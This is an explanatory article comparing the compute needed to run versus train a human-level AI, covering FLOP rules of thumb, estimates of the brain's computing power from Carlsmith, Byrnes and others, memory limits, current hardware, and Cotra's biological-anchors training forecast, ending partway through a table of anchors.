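# Running a human-level AI versus training one: how the computing requirements compare

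## What has to be compared, and why running is not the same as training

The computing requirements of human-level AI are the amounts of computation needed to build and operate a system that can do the mental work people do. Discussion of them usually starts from the human brain, which already does that work. Researchers estimate how many arithmetic operations per second would be enough to do what a brain does, and then look for a computer that fast. That computer would still need a program, and for present-day AI the program comes from training, a long computation that adjusts the system to fit a great many examples. Training can take vastly more operations than any single use of the finished system, so a forecaster needs an estimate of the computation used in training as well as the brain's speed.

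The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both forecast when computers would become equivalent, in some sense, to the brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), sets out the basic objection to such forecasts, which is that hardware is useless without software, and the right software might be very hard to create. Moravec and Kurzweil knew this and offered further arguments in response. In machine learning, the objection is more specifically that a developer needs enough hardware to train a system as well as to run it, and training involves running it many times. For example, AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go, trained on about 5 million games.

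### Units, and the two rules of thumb

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers. FLOP measure an amount of computation, as litres measure an amount of water. FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, is a rate, like litres per minute. A computer running at 1e14 FLOP/s (a 1 followed by 14 zeros) performs 8.64e18 FLOP in a day. Estimates for the brain are rates and training budgets are totals, so comparing them requires choosing a length of time, and people choose very different lengths.

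Present AI systems are mostly neural networks, whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are pieces a little shorter than a word on average. In a forward pass, the computer combines the numbers that represent a token with the parameters, layer after layer, to predict the next token. During training, the computer compares that prediction with the token that came next. A procedure called backpropagation then works back through the layers to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, and a weight update shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Ordinary use, called inference, consists only of forward passes and leaves the parameters unchanged.

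*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives two rules of thumb for estimating the compute needed to run and train a model. Running a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP per token, because the forward pass uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. Training therefore takes about 6N FLOP per token, or 6ND FLOP for D tokens.

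The backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass because it contains two calculations. The appendix to *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of Earth-observation data, describes them for a single layer with n parameters. One calculation finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, and this result is used to correct the layer below. The other finds how the error depends on the layer's weights. Each takes 2n FLOP, the same as the forward calculation. The weight update adds little computation because it happens only once per batch of text. Kaplan and colleagues mostly used batches of 512 sequences with 1,024 tokens each, so one update covered about half a million tokens.

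The rules leave out attention, the step in which a transformer, the standard design for language models, relates each token to the earlier ones in the input. Attention takes more computation as the input gets longer. By Kaplan and colleagues' formulas, the extra computation relative to 2N is the input length divided by twelve times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside it). For a model 1,600 wide reading 1,024 tokens, that is about 5 percent. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, likewise ignores attention because it typically used less than 10 percent of the total computation. But a model 16,000 wide reading 200,000 tokens would use about as much computation on attention as on everything else, unless its designers had found a form of attention that needs less.

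A second correction applies to N, because the rules assume a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. Many models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for those N should include only the active ones. The GPT-3 paper makes this adjustment for T5, an earlier model with two halves, by counting half its parameters for each token.

The calculations that follow all use the same hypothetical model. It has 1 trillion active parameters, was trained on 20 trillion tokens, and produces 50 tokens per second.

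| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Processing one token | 2 × 1e12 | 2e12 FLOP |
| Running one copy | 2e12 × 50 | 1e14 FLOP/s |
| Training | 6 × 1e12 × 2e13 | 1.2e26 FLOP |

### The argument, and who rejects which part

The case against dating human-level AI by the speed of computers goes as follows.

1. Available hardware can match the brain's throughput, meaning the operations per second that suffice to do what a brain does.
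2. The brain's abilities come from learning, which continues throughout life.
3. Known ways of producing comparable abilities need far more compute than running the result.
4. So the date of hardware parity, when computers match the brain's throughput, is not the date of human-level AI.

Premise 1 depends on estimates that remain very uncertain. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, and puts the chance that the task requires more than 1e21 below 10 percent. Some people reject the premise outright. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, describes sceptics who hold that running a human-level system on computer chips would take an exorbitant or even impossible amount of compute and electricity. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, is a common name for such a system.)

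The sceptics' case is weaker than it once was. The fastest machine Carlsmith mentions, the billion-dollar Fugaku supercomputer, performed about 4e17 FLOP/s. By the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had access to computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million H100s. The H100, an Nvidia chip, has a peak speed of roughly 1e15 FLOP/s, so the total was about 1.7e21 FLOP/s. That would be enough to run even a brain at the top of Carlsmith's range, though only one.

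Those who reject premise 2 say that evolution did much of the brain's training before birth. If so, a child has an enormous head start over a network whose parameters begin at random, and childhood is the wrong thing to compare with a training run. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, answers that the genome is too small to hold the results of that much training. It holds about 3 gigabytes by Patel's count, of which 1 to 2 percent codes for proteins, while the parameters of a leading model fill terabytes. Patel thinks it likelier that evolution found good settings and goals for the learning process, and that the equivalent of parameter training still happens within a lifetime.

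This seems right about where the knowledge is stored. It does not establish how much computation went into finding the settings, and somebody who had to repeat that search could need a very large amount. So premise 2 can still hold despite the objection, but how much computation training requires remains an open question.

The second half of premise 2, that learning never stops, also matters because Carlsmith's estimate for the brain includes compute for learning as well as for signalling between cells. The figure of 2N per token includes no learning, so comparing a brain estimate with inference compute means comparing a system that learns as it runs with one that does not. If the example model did a full training step on every token it handled, it would need 3e14 FLOP/s to run instead of 1e14, assuming such a simple procedure would work.

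Premise 3 is the most sharply disputed. Byrnes expects a future kind of AI that learns more like the brain does. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that something like one consumer gaming graphics card would be enough both to train a human-level system from scratch and to run it. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster whom Byrnes quotes in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, had given a reason to doubt estimates this low. If the computation in one human lifetime were about enough for training, there would be a substantial chance that someone could have trained a transformative system with less compute than the largest training run of 2019, which used about 1e23 FLOP.

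In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes responds to the general form of this objection, that somebody would already have found such a powerful method. Byrnes replies that simple, valuable ideas sometimes go unnoticed for years, as wheels on suitcases did, and that at least one important learning method remains undiscovered, because nobody has yet explained how the human cortex works. This is a fair answer to the claim that no such method can exist, but it gives little support to any particular estimate of how much computing the method would need. For that estimate, Byrnes relies on an interpretation of what the brain computes.

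Byrnes could accept premise 3 as worded, since it refers to *known* ways. The dispute is over whether it will stay true. Byrnes also accepts the conclusion, but for a different reason, because Byrnes thinks the hardware is already fast enough and an idea is missing. Byrnes estimated in 2025 that more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance instead saw language models as on a continuous path to superintelligence. For someone who assumes that path, the number to forecast is the training compute it requires.

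Moravec and Kurzweil come closest to denying the conclusion. They accepted that software was a separate problem, but still made the date of hardware parity prominent in their forecasts. Carlsmith suggests a way to keep part of their approach. Training uses computation and data to produce software that nobody knows how to write by hand, so a forecast that includes the computation needed for training is also a first step toward quantifying the software problem.

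### Three questions that often run together

A claim that there is, or is not, "enough compute" for human-level AI may be about whether the hardware could run such a system, whether anyone can train it, or whether all the copies in use consume more compute than the training did. These questions can have different answers.

To run a system, hardware must both perform enough FLOP/s and read from memory fast enough. The RTX 4090, the gaming card that Byrnes has in mind, performs 8.3e13 FLOP/s, nearly the 1e14 that the example model needs, but it can read only about 1e12 bytes per second from its memory. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up 1e12 bytes, and the card would have to read all of them for every token. It would therefore produce about one token per second, although its FLOP/s would be enough for about forty. Its memory is also too small to hold that many parameters. Byrnes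 avoids the problem by arguing that a human-level system would need to store far less. Companies that serve large models avoid it by spreading the parameters over many chips and processing many users' tokens each time the chips read the parameters.

Running a model also differs from training it in how much of the work can be done at once. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts one pass through the layers for a whole prompt, but a separate pass for each token of the answer, with these passes done one after another. A 10,000-token prompt and a 10,000-token answer therefore take similar amounts of arithmetic, but the answer takes much longer. In training, the whole text is available from the start, so the computer can work on many positions at once.

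Whether anyone can train the system depends on the total computation required and how long they are willing to wait. Hardware just fast enough to run one copy of the example model would take about 38,000 years to train it. A hundred thousand H100s working at 40 percent of their peak speed would finish in about 35 days. The size of the largest data centres is therefore a much better guide to who can train the system than whether one machine is fast enough to run it.

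6ND covers only the final training run, and developers spend heavily on experiments before it. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. The shares were 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. A newcomer who already knew what worked might skip many of these experiments, but a developer trying to reach human-level AI first could not count on that.

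The total computing used by all the copies depends on how much people use them. Since processing a token takes 2N FLOP and training took 6ND, use overtakes training once the copies have processed three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. For the example model, that is 60 trillion tokens. One copy would take the same 38,000 years to process that many, but a million copies running day and night would take two weeks.

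Epoch AI wrote in 2023 that inference over a model's lifetime often costs far more than training it. Company accounts can seem to contradict this. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference that year, according to figures Epoch AI drew from press reports. Anthropic's compute bill reached $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts the share spent on serving customers at less than a third.

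The two sets of figures are consistent if experiments are counted separately from final training runs. In 2025, OpenAI used about as much compute for inference as for all its research. If final runs were still about a tenth of research compute, inference used roughly ten times as much compute as final runs.

A developer can also afford to spend more on training a model that will be heavily used. Patel observes that a person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer would never repay the cost of that education, and could then work on only one project at a time. A developer trains a model once and spreads the expense over billions of sessions, so even very inefficient training can pay for itself. A method that needs far more compute than a brain is therefore not necessarily impractical.

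## How to estimate the computing power a brain uses

In 1988, Moravec estimated that a computer would need about 1e9 calculations per second to detect edges and motion as the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does. He scaled this up to 1e14 for the whole brain. In 1999, Kurzweil multiplied 100 trillion connections between brain cells by 200 calculations per second each and got 2e16 calculations per second. Moravec answered the objection about software by telling one critic that computer power determined the pace of AI for the time being, and Kurzweil devoted a chapter of a 2005 book to the problem.

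Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, lists nine estimates made, like Kurzweil's, by multiplying the number of connections by how often signals cross them. They range from 1e12 to 1e17, mostly because they assume different numbers of connections and signalling rates. Their rough agreement is little reason to trust the method, since they all use it.

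The choice of what to model makes a much bigger difference. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that imitating a brain could take from 1e15 FLOP/s, for a model of whole populations of cells, to 1e43 FLOP/s, for a model of single molecules. Carlsmith therefore asks the narrower question of how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any mental task that a brain can do. The answer is not a direct estimate of the minimum. Carlsmith compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If the bridge contains 100,000 bricks, that many are enough to cross the river, but a better engineer might need far fewer.

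### Counting spikes

Carlsmith puts most weight on the "mechanistic method", which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's cells. A process inside a cell can affect what a person does only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to other cells. The model therefore has to reproduce the signals and can leave out or simplify the rest. The sum has three terms:

Total FLOP/s = standard neuron signalling + learning + other signalling

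Neurons, the brain's main signalling cells, send out brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels to junctions called synapses, where it usually releases chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to send its own spike. The main way to estimate the brain's computing power is to count the spikes arriving at synapses and assign each arrival an amount of computation.

| Step | Low | High |
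|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 1e14 | 1e15 |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spikes through synapses per second | 1e13 | 1e15 |
| FLOP per spike through a synapse | 1 | 100 |
| Total | 1e13 FLOP/s | 1e17 FLOP/s |

Many earlier estimates used a rate of 10 or even 100 spikes per second per neuron. But Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of only 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. He estimated the average in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, at 0.16 spikes per second. Recordings from living brains often show higher rates, though they may over-represent the most active cells.

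The low estimate of 1 FLOP assumes that a spike adds a fixed amount, the strength of the synapse, to the receiving neuron's voltage. This takes an addition but no multiplication, because a spike either arrives or does not. The high estimate of 100 FLOP allows for more complicated effects. Rahul Sarpeshkar, for example, counts 40 FLOP for the way a spike's influence rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. Synapse strengths seem to carry only a few bits of information each, so Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic, which is less demanding than the usual 16-bit or 32-bit arithmetic, is precise enough.

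The model must also calculate when each neuron fires. There are about 1e11 neurons, so a total of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s allows between 100 and 1 million FLOP/s for each. An "integrate-and-fire" model, which adds up a neuron's inputs until the voltage crosses a threshold, takes about 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions into and out of the cell, takes about a million. Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider this level of detail unnecessary.

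The low totals depend on the assumption that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond would make 1e17 to 1e18 updates per second, regardless of the number of spikes.

Learning, the second term, covers changes in synapse strength and in neurons' electrical properties, as well as the growth and death of synapses and neurons. Carlsmith calls the compute it requires a significant source of uncertainty but thinks it fits within the same range. Several models of learning require no more than that, and some learning processes are slow, so a computer might not have to update them as often as it handles spikes. Present AI models give this view some support, because a full training step on every token only triples their compute, which hardly matters in a range this wide. However, the brain's learning rule is unknown and could require more.

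The third term covers all other signalling between cells, such as slower chemical signals, local electric fields, and signals from cells other than neurons. Carlsmith accepts that some of these matter. But each is slower, less precise in where it acts, less common, or less clearly relevant to mental tasks than ordinary spikes, so modelling them should add little to the total.

### Other ways to reach a number

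Carlsmith compares the spike count with results from three other methods. One scales up from a part of the brain whose function computers can imitate, a second uses physical limits on energy, and a third uses the rate at which the brain moves information.

| Evidence | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Spikes through synapses | 1e13 to 1e17 |
| Retina, from Moravec's figure | 1e12 to 1e15 |
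| Retina, from deep neural networks | 1e16 to 1e20 |
| Visual cortex | 1e13 to 3e17 |
| Energy limit | at most about 7e21 |
| Communication | from 1e14 or less up to 3e17 |

The two retina estimates differ because they assume the retina does different things. Moravec's estimate of 1e9 calculations per second covers detecting edges and motion, but the retina also anticipates movement, signals when something expected fails to appear, and adapts to the light. Neural networks that predict the spikes leaving the retina capture more of this, and need roughly 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s for all of its million or so output cells. To scale from the retina to the whole brain, Carlsmith multiplies by between 1,000 and 1 million, depending on whether the comparison uses mass, volume, energy, neurons or synapses, which adds three orders of magnitude of uncertainty. The networks may also use far more computation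 than the retina's tasks require.

For the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, Carlsmith starts from an image classifier that takes 1e9 FLOP per picture. At ten pictures per second, about as fast as people can recognise them, the classifier needs 1e10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith then guesses that human-level recognition would take 100 times more, and that the brain uses about 1 percent of the visual cortex for it, or between 0.01 and 0.1 percent of the whole brain. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s, and less moderate guesses give the wider range in the table. Carlsmith describes these inputs as very made-up. To get a much higher total, however, someone would have to believe that the classifier does only a minute fraction of the work of a minute part of the brain.

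The energy limit comes from Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Ordinary FLOP erase bits, so even an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform only about 7e21 FLOP per second. The brain might escape this limit in theory, because a system can compute while erasing very few bits. Even so, most of the experts who discussed it with Carlsmith thought the real requirement was far below this limit. Byrnes supports their view by pointing out that the fibre carrying a spike away from a neuron uses energy along its whole length just to move one bit.

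Two estimates based on communication within the brain differ widely. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, judged that the brain moves information no faster than a V100, an Nvidia chip that performs about 1e14 FLOP/s, and so may compute no faster. The research group AI Impacts treated each spike through a synapse as one step across a network, and estimated that the brain takes 2e13 to 6e14 steps per second. Eight leading supercomputers performed about 500 to 600 FLOP per step. At that ratio, the brain would perform 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s.

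Carlsmith's overall judgement is that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and that more than 1e21 is unlikely to be needed. This judgement therefore rests mainly on the spike count. The central figure is the middle of that range in orders of magnitude. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and found no consensus. He warns that those who agreed to talk may have leaned toward lower numbers.

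### The case for 1e14 or less

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes starts with the same count but lowers it. Byrnes prefers 1e14 synapses because the higher figure seems to be based on every neuron having as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex. Byrnes also prefers the lower firing rate and sees no need for more than 1 FLOP per spike.

Byrnes argues that even that is the computing power needed to simulate neurons, when a computer needs only to do what the neurons accomplish. A laptop's processor can multiply two numbers directly. It could instead simulate a pocket calculator, transistor by transistor, and have the simulated calculator multiply them, but that would take orders of magnitude longer. Games consoles provide a real example. The Super Nintendo of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. Decades later, a programmer struggled to make a perfectly faithful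 imitation keep up on a PC running at 3 gigahertz, a thousand times faster. Yet 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s had run less exact imitations on which people could play the same games.

By analogy, Byrnes divides the estimate by perhaps 100, without claiming to justify the number, and calls 1e14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus disagreed. In early 2023, their median estimate for a human-level system five years after its first demonstration was 3e17 FLOP/s.

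The analogy shows that imitating a machine's parts can take far more computing power than doing its job. But the console imitations that needed little computing power worked because programmers knew what the games were supposed to do and which errors players would tolerate. Nobody has the equivalent knowledge about the cortex. Byrnes's estimate assumes that somebody has found out, since it describes a system about three years after the method for building human-level AI has become widely known. The first such system could need much more computing power. Byrnes thinks the most likely way for the estimate to be badly wrong is that researchers miss some principle the brain uses and make up for it with brute force.

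### The case for 1e20 or more

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimate the brain's computing power at 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s, at least a million times Byrnes's bound. They think AI could need more or less than this, because engineers face fewer constraints than evolution did but early versions of a technology tend to be inefficient. They give 80 percent odds that the requirement is within four orders of magnitude of the brain's in either direction, which includes the upper end of Carlsmith's range. Because their estimate for the brain is high and they expect hardware to improve slowly, they give only a 16 percent chance that, if the necessary algorithms exist by 2043, running the system will cost less than $25 an hour.

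Research on single neurons provides some support for figures this high. A neuron receives its inputs along branching fibres called dendrites, where they can interact before reaching the cell body. *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2021) measured how complicated the resulting output is. The researchers fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of a neuron from the rodent cortex and trained artificial networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. They needed a network of five to eight layers to predict it accurately. When they removed the model's NMDA receptors, whose response to an input depends on the local voltage, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

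Carlsmith calculated that a seven-layer network from an earlier version of this study performs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions per simulated millisecond, or 2e10 FLOP/s. Running one such network for each of 1e11 neurons would require 2e21 FLOP/s.

There are good reasons to doubt that a brain's abilities require this much computing power. The researchers thought a smaller network could probably do the same job. They were also trying to match exact spike times and voltages, and the brain may not depend on such precision. Davies, in *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power*, points out that the network is about 2,000 times faster to compute than the equations it replaces. If replacing the equations can save that much computation, some other description probably needs even less.

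Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now head of Anthropic, suggested a reason to expect that dendrites can be simulated with less computation. Their branches only merge on the way to the cell body, so the number of places where groups of inputs combine cannot exceed the number of inputs. Carlsmith gives the example of a neuron with 1,000 inputs. Adding the inputs and putting the sum through one nonlinear step (one whose output is not proportional to its input) takes 1,010 FLOP. Dividing them among ten branches, each with its own nonlinear step, takes 1,120. Artificial networks need far more computation because each unit usually receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The saving is less certain if the computer has to recalculate every branch each millisecond, even when no spikes arrive. In that case, 100 branches per neuron could raise the total a hundredfold.

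The Hebrew University group behind the 2021 study has since turned to human neurons, and its newest results drew wide attention in July 2026. Steigman (2026), in *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power*, announced that one human neuron has capabilities equivalent to those of a deep neural network. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues described the research in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* as *Dendritic morphology and synaptic nonlinearities enhance functional complexity in human cortical neurons*. They trained three-layer networks of one fixed design to imitate 24 modelled cells, 12 human and 12 rat, and scored how far the predictions fell short. A higher score means a cell is harder to imitate, and the human cells averaged 0.38 while the rat cells averaged 0.22.

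That difference is statistically clear, but it tells us little about how much compute a brain needs. The scores correspond, by the paper's formula, to accuracies of about 0.994 for human cells and 0.997 for rat cells, on a measure where 1 means the network perfectly separates milliseconds with a spike from those without. Because spikes are rare, a network can score this high and still miss some of them. Imitating a human cell as closely as a rat cell would presumably take a larger network, which would push the total above 2e21. But the scores can't be converted into FLOP/s, and nobody has shown that thinking depends on the details the small network misses.

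Carlsmith wrote that it would be very strong evidence for high figures if a single biological neuron performed a useful task that people thought required a very large network. *What can a neuron compute* (2026) reports something similar in simulation. After its synapses were adjusted, a modelled rat neuron could classify images and sounds much better than simple model neurons could. It also learned to tell whether a string of ten bits contained an odd or even number of ones. This is good evidence that a neuron can do more than add up its inputs, at least if the detailed model is accurate. It is weaker evidence for 2e10 FLOP/s per neuron, because some of these tasks need only small networks, such as one with ten hidden units for the ten-bit problem.

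### Memory as a separate limit

All these estimates assume that the computer has enough memory and can read it fast enough. Byrnes estimates the memory needed from how much an adult knows. Perhaps a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge that language models also have, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip. Byrnes guesses that GPT-3 could be compressed to 100 gigabytes and holds 100 times as much of this knowledge as any person. A person's share would then take about 1 gigabyte, and the whole cortex would need about 10. A person who stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate about the same amount.

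Ten gigabytes spread over 100 trillion synapses is about a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes finds that plausible because synapses calculate as well as store, so a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses. An RTX 4090 gaming card could read all 10 gigabytes a hundred times per second. Byrnes doubts that thinking requires reading so much so often, since most memories go unused until something triggers them, and gives 75 percent odds that one such card could run a human-level system at human speed.

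In June 2024, Byrnes corrected two parts of this argument. Byrnes raised the bound from 10 gigabytes to 100 because one man, Kim Peek, had reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books nearly word for word. The card could read 100 gigabytes only ten times per second, and its 24 gigabytes of memory could not hold it all. Byrnes also corrected the argument to say that a system needs more room for learning than its finished knowledge takes up. Byrnes now thinks the extra room lets the system keep track of a huge number of unlikely ideas in case evidence for one of them builds up. Byrnes kept the 75 percent figure, partly based on a guess that this tracking accounts for less than 1 percent of the brain's signalling.

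Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brain-like AI, thinks training a human-level system would take about 1,000 graphics chips because of the memory it needs, not the speed. Byrnes reports the objection that a system that packs its knowledge into less memory must do more computation each time it uses that knowledge.

A comment under Byrnes's post points out that graphics chips reach their top speed only on dense blocks of numbers, while each neuron connects to only a small share of its neighbours. The comment estimates that filling the gaps with zeros and updating everything 100 times per second would take 1e17 FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's figure. Even if the chip skips the zeros, 1e14 operations per second would require the memory bandwidth of a hundred RTX 4090s if the chip has to fetch about one byte for every operation.

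Cannell's objection implies that GPT-3, because it stores information compactly, should use more computation than the brain. Byrnes replies that it seems to use less. If a thought takes 0.3 seconds, the language areas of the cortex use about 3e12 FLOP to produce it. Byrnes estimates that a forward and a backward pass through GPT-3, which he treats as a comparable step, takes 3e11. But by the 6N rule, a model with 175 billion parameters needs about 1e12 FLOP for that step, which reduces GPT-3's advantage from a factor of ten to a factor of three. The inputs are too rough for a factor of three to show whether GPT-3 uses less computation than the brain.

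The amount of hardware needed depends heavily on which estimate is right. Storing one byte for each of 1e14 synapses takes 100 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 1,250 H100s at 80 gigabytes each. On Byrnes's count of spikes, the arithmetic for the same synapses would use at most a tenth of one H100's computing power.

### Today's hardware against the estimates

The table below covers only arithmetic and assumes that chips run at their peak speed, which they rarely do. The last column uses OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, equal to about 1.7 million H100s.

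| Estimate | FLOP/s | H100s per brain | Brains on 1.7 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's upper bound | 1e14 | 0.1 | 17 million |
| Carlsmith's central estimate | 1e15 | 1 | 1.7 million |
| Top of the spike count | 1e17 | 100 | 17,000 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, low end | 1e20 | 100,000 | 17 |
| A deep network for every neuron | 2e21 | 2 million | fewer than 1 |

The H100 dates from 2022. Nvidia rates its 2026 chip, Rubin, at about 5e16 operations per second, but only for 4-bit numbers, which have half the precision Carlsmith guesses would be adequate.

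The leading AI developers do not publish how many parameters their models use per token, so a comparison with a frontier model has to assume a number. The example model, with 1 trillion active parameters, needs 1e14 FLOP/s to produce 50 tokens per second. That is a tenth of Carlsmith's central estimate, even though the model writes much faster than people talk. At a speaking pace of 150 words per minute, it would need less than 1e13 FLOP/s, which is below the entire range that the spike count gives. This does not prove that the brain estimates are too high, because a person who is talking also sees, moves and learns, and a model may write many tokens of reasoning for each token of its answer.

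If about 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, a shortage of computing power no longer explains why no one has a program that can do everything a brain can. Memory and producing the program remain problems, and the date when chips reached 1e15 FLOP/s doesn't indicate how long either will take to solve. A much higher estimate for the brain wouldn't prove that human-level AI is out of reach, because another design might need less computing power than the brain does.

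## How to estimate the compute needed for training

An estimate of the brain's computing power suggests how fast a human-level system would have to run. To estimate the compute needed to train that system, a forecaster also has to estimate how much experience it would need to learn from. Cotra (2020) set out an influential way of doing this in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. She uses transformative AI (TAI) to mean a system that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster. That is a different target from matching a person at everything, though she thought a single transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. All her figures assume the algorithms of 2020 and a few years of work to apply them.

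### From running speed to training budget

Cotra's formula is:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the system uses per "subjective second", the amount of thinking a person would do in one second. Running the system at ten times human speed fits ten subjective seconds into each real one but doesn't change the total compute. H, the horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds of experience the system needs to get one useful piece of feedback, so F times H is the compute needed for one training sample. P is the number of parameters, and a model of that size needs K × P^α samples, according to a scaling law based on earlier machine-learning results.

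For a language model, one sample is roughly one token, so the calculation resembles the 2ND rule for running a model with N parameters on D tokens. The formula has no separate factor for the backward pass, but adding one would only triple the result.

The procedure has four steps.

1. Estimate F. Cotra starts from 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain and multiplies by ten, because she expects the designs of 2020 to be less efficient. That gives 1e16.
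2. Choose a model size. Common neural networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass. Cotra thinks 0.1 to 10 passes per second would be enough, since synapses carry a spike 0.1 to 2 times per second, people speak about 2.5 words per second, and even fighter pilots take about a tenth of a second to react. She settles on a ratio of about 30 FLOP per second for each parameter, so P is 3e14.
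3. Find the number of samples. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, a model ten times larger needs about six times as many samples. A model with 3e14 parameters needs 6.5e14, or about two per parameter.
4. Choose a horizon length and multiply.

| | Short horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per subjective second (F) | 1e16 FLOP | 1e16 FLOP |
| Horizon length (H) | 32 seconds | 1 year, or 3.2e7 seconds |
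| Samples | 6.5e14 | 6.5e14 |
| Training compute | 2e32 FLOP | 2e38 FLOP |
| Total experience | 660 million years | 650 trillion years |

Cotra's own medians are 1e31 for short horizons and 1e38 for long ones. They differ from the table because she gave each input a range of possible values and combined the ranges. In *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander (2022) approximates her medians by multiplying the horizon length in seconds by 1e30.

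Training compute grows faster than model size. A model ten times larger uses ten times as much compute on each sample and also needs more samples, so training it takes about 60 times as much compute. But the two cases in the table have the same model size, and the factor of a million between them comes entirely from the horizon length.

### Choosing the horizon length

Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought that anything from one second to several years was plausible.

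The case for short horizons is that a lot of useful work gives quick feedback. To automate customer service, for example, a developer could train a model on general text, then on call transcripts, then on people's ratings of its answers. A call lasts a few minutes, but much of the training would teach the model to produce sensible English, and for that it gets feedback on every token.

The case for long horizons starts from how slowly AI systems learned in 2020. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 years of play, while professional players practise for a few years. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read. Programmers had used the standard training procedure for decades without making it dramatically more efficient, so Cotra doubted that anyone would soon write one that learns as efficiently as people do. She thought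 developers would more likely need meta-learning, in which ordinary training produces a model with its own, better way of learning.

That could make each sample very long. To find out which of two models is better at learning a profession, a developer may have to let both try for months. Natural selection also needed long samples, since an animal's ability to learn affected its number of offspring only over a lifetime. Cotra therefore took the length of a generation as a starting guess for H.

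Cotra worked through a smaller case, a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. If it had 3e9 parameters, ran at 1e11 FLOP/s and needed an hour of play to show how well it learns, training it would take about 2e25 FLOP, which would have cost $200 million in 2020. She thought this could explain why nobody had yet built one.

Developers can also shorten a horizon. Human raters can approve of a model's work long before its benefits appear, as a teacher does with homework. Developers can also train a model on short steps of reasoning and then chain the steps together. Some long-term skills may also matter less than they seem. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 had a horizon of about two minutes, yet it beat people in games that last about twenty minutes because its quick tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

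Most real tasks mix short and long horizons, and the average depends heavily on the mixture. If only 1 percent of the samples take a year each, the average is more than three days. Cotra also tried a gradual mixture, with timescales rising by factors of ten from one second to a billion seconds. If 80 percent of the samples have the shortest timescale, 80 percent of the remainder have the next, and so on, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If the share at each step is 20 percent, the average is 4.4 years.

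Horizon length is the weakest input in the formula because changing the share from 80 to 20 percent multiplies the training estimate by about 150,000, and nobody knows the right share for a human-level system.

### Six anchors and their weights

Cotra considered six "anchors", each using a different biological quantity to estimate the training compute, and gave each a probability.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
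|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles one person's growing up | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like speed, with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like speed, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, with feedback after 1 to 32 years | 3e33 | 10% |
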